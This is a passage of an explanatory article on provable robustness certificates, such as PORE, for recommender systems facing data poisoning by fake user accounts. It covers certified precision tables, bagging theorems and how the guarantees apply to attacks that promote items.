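| MovieLens 1M | BPR | 0.324 | 0.363 |

The ensemble loses almost no precision, and with BPR on the larger dataset it gains some. These runs used subsets of 300 and 1,000 users, larger than the certificates' defaults of 200 and 500. With subsets of 300 on MovieLens 100K, the certificate could not cover more than six fake users. But Jia and colleagues found that precision without an attack was similar across subset sizes, so the comparison is probably fair.

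### Accuracy that the proof guarantees

If the operator sets $I_u$ to the test items, $r$ is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack with up to $e$ fake users. Dividing $r$ by $N$ gives the user's certified precision, and dividing it by the number of test items gives certified recall. Averaging each over the real users gives certified precision and recall for the whole system.

*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared PORE with its own method on MovieLens 100K, training on 85 per cent of each user's ratings. This leaves fewer test items to find, so precision starts lower.

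| Fake users | Certified precision, PORE | Certified precision, Lai and colleagues | Certified recall, PORE | Certified recall, Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.209 | 0.170 | 0.174 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

Three fake accounts reduce PORE's guaranteed precision by almost three quarters, from an average of two relevant films in each list of ten to just over half a film. The figure for ten fake users probably comes from subsets smaller than 200, since with 200 almost nobody would qualify.

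PORE's actual precision under attack is likely to be much higher than these minimums. The proof allows for a single fake user dictating the votes of a recommender trained on 199 real people, and few real algorithms are that easy to control. Jia and colleagues suggest that a proof tailored to one base algorithm could give a better bound. Because the current proof covers any base algorithm, $r=0$ does not prove that a successful attack exists.

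They also suggest limiting how many films a fake user can rate. Their theorem allows each one to rate all 1,682, which would be easy to spot. Lai and colleagues follow this suggestion with a cap of $\tau$ ratings per fake user, set to 10 in the table. Their method creates each random dataset by deleting whole users with probability $p_n$ and single ratings with probability $p_e$. The chance that no fake rating survives is

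$$\hat p=\left(p_n+(1-p_n)\,p_e^{\tau}\right)^{e}$$

because a fake user disappears if the method deletes either the user or all $\tau$ of their ratings. Suppose both probabilities are 0.8. With three fake users who rate ten films each, $\hat p$ is 0.55. If each rates 50 films, it is 0.51, the same as with no cap at all.

A cap of ten is also hard to justify. Every MovieLens user has at least 20 ratings, and the attacks described earlier often used 30 to 50 filler films. To enforce the cap, an operator would have to discard most of the ratings real users enter. The higher figures in the table therefore cover a narrower set of attacks than PORE's do.

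### Why ordinary bagging certifies nothing here

PORE builds on bagging, an old technique for classifiers that trains many models on random samples of the data and takes a majority vote. Jia, Cao and Gong proved a certificate for bagging in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 images each. The vote was provably correct for 91.1 per cent of test images even if an attacker had changed, deleted or inserted 100 training images.

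When the attacker can only insert examples, the number of insertions their theorem covers is

$$e^*=\left\lceil n\left((1+\Delta)^{1/s}-1\right)-1\right\rceil$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the vote shares of the winning label and the runner-up. Every classifier votes on every image, so the gap can be close to 1. In a recommender, only the subsets that include Alice vote for her, so the gap is at most $s/n$. Because $(1+1/n)^s$ is never less than $1+s/n$, the formula then gives zero for any choice of $n$ and $s$. For 943 users and $s=200$, the expression inside the brackets is $0.91-1=-0.09$, which rounds up to zero.

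This is consistent with PORE's experiments, where Jia and colleagues adapted ordinary bagging to recommenders and its certified precision on MovieLens 10M fell to zero with a single fake user. PORE does better partly because it bounds several films together, which is the reason they give, and partly because its proof uses the fact that a subset without Alice cannot vote on her recommendations. The general theorem has to allow for hostile votes from every contaminated subset. With $s=200$, excluding votes from subsets without Alice makes a certificate possible for up to two fake users, and the joint bound extends it to ten.

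PORE still treats each user separately, as if the attacker could design a different set of fake profiles against each one, although a real attacker has to choose one set for everybody. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same problem in classifiers. It uses integer programming to compute the largest number of predictions that one attack can change at once. It also replaces random sampling with a fixed hash function, which controls how many of the models each poisoned example can reach. A collective certificate for recommenders could guarantee more on average than PORE does.

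Researchers have continued to develop certificates for other models. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) certifies standard training procedures without modifying them. Its method is both sound and complete, so when it issues no certificate, a successful attack exists within the stated limits. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) generalises the random-sampling approach for classifiers and includes several earlier methods as special cases. To use either for recommendations, researchers would have to extend it from a single predicted label to a ranked list, as PORE did for bagging.

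### Promotion of a chosen item

Most shilling attacks aim to promote an item, and PORE's guarantee offers little protection against that. If $r$ of the ten places on a list are safe, the attacker can still compete for the others. With $N'=1$ and one fake user, $r$ cannot exceed 8 on MovieLens 100K, so at least two places are open, and a push attack needs only one. The IndirectAD attack can promote an item with only a handful of accounts, though Mao and colleagues caution that they did not test it against a working site's fraud and bot detection.

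Jia and colleagues leave this problem to future work. They describe the goal as an upper limit on the number of real users who would see the target item.

Theorem 1 already implies a weak version. It holds for any set $I_u$, so the operator can set $I_u$ to every film except the target. If $r=N$ for that set, the target cannot be on the user's list. When the operator repeats this for every user, the fraction of users for whom $r<N$ is an upper bound on the target's hit ratio.

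The attacker can now give every corrupted vote to one film, so the joint bound no longer helps. The probability of the tenth-best film on Alice's list has to exceed the target's probability plus $\sigma$. With $N'=1$, the tenth-best film can have a probability of at most 0.021, which is less than the $\sigma$ of 0.057 for one fake user. With $N'=10$, the certificate can work for some people. If 80 per cent of the recommenders trained on Alice's ratings suggest each of her ten films, those films each have a probability of 0.17. The certificate then guarantees that a target no recommender suggests stays off her list with one or two fake users, but the proof fails at three.

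The closest recent certificate limits promotion, but for a different kind of attack. In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) study new short videos that nobody has watched yet. A creator can promote such a video by adding a caption to its cover or hashtags to its title. Their ranker scores the video mainly on its footage and lets the cover and title change the score by at most $\gamma$, so they can calculate the furthest any such edit could raise the video in each user's ranking.

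On a ranker without this protection, the best edits Wang and colleagues found raised a video by an average of 29 percentile points among audiences unrelated to it. With $\gamma=0.02$, the gain was 5.4 points, and the proved limit was 7.5. The certificate doesn't cover the footage, and replacing half the footage with clips from popular videos still raised a video by about 24 points. Wang and colleagues also assume that the creator controls no other accounts, which excludes shilling.

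The proof is short because the attacker can affect the score only through one capped term. In ordinary collaborative filtering, fake ratings can affect everything the model learns. The Influence Limiter also caps each account's effect, but it unavoidably loses some genuine information in doing so.

### Data that may already contain fake users

To compute $r$, PORE needs a rating matrix with no fake users. Jia and colleagues suggest sampling one from clean data, but an operator usually has only the ratings the site has received. If some of those are already fake, the theorem still holds, but it limits only the effect of adding $e$ more fake users. A film that earlier fake accounts pushed onto Alice's list might then receive a certificate.

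The operator wants to know whether the list would be much the same without the fake users already in the data. Answering that means reasoning from the received data back to the smaller clean dataset inside it. The 2020 bagging theorem can do this for classifiers because it covers deleted training examples as well as inserted ones, but PORE's theorem covers only insertions.

The same kind of counting works in reverse when comparing two films. Suppose one of 943 accounts is fake and $s=200$. Then a fraction $\frac{200}{943}\times\frac{199}{942}=0.045$ of all subsets contains both Alice and the fake user. If one film leads another by more than 0.045 in the received votes, it would still lead if the operator removed every vote from those subsets. The operator doesn't have to know which account is fake.

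A complete certificate of this kind would still need a limit on the number of fake accounts already present. On a site as small as MovieLens 100K, an operator could get that limit from the random checks described earlier. If 11 or more of the 943 accounts were fake, checking about 225 accounts at random would find at least one fake 95 per cent of the time.
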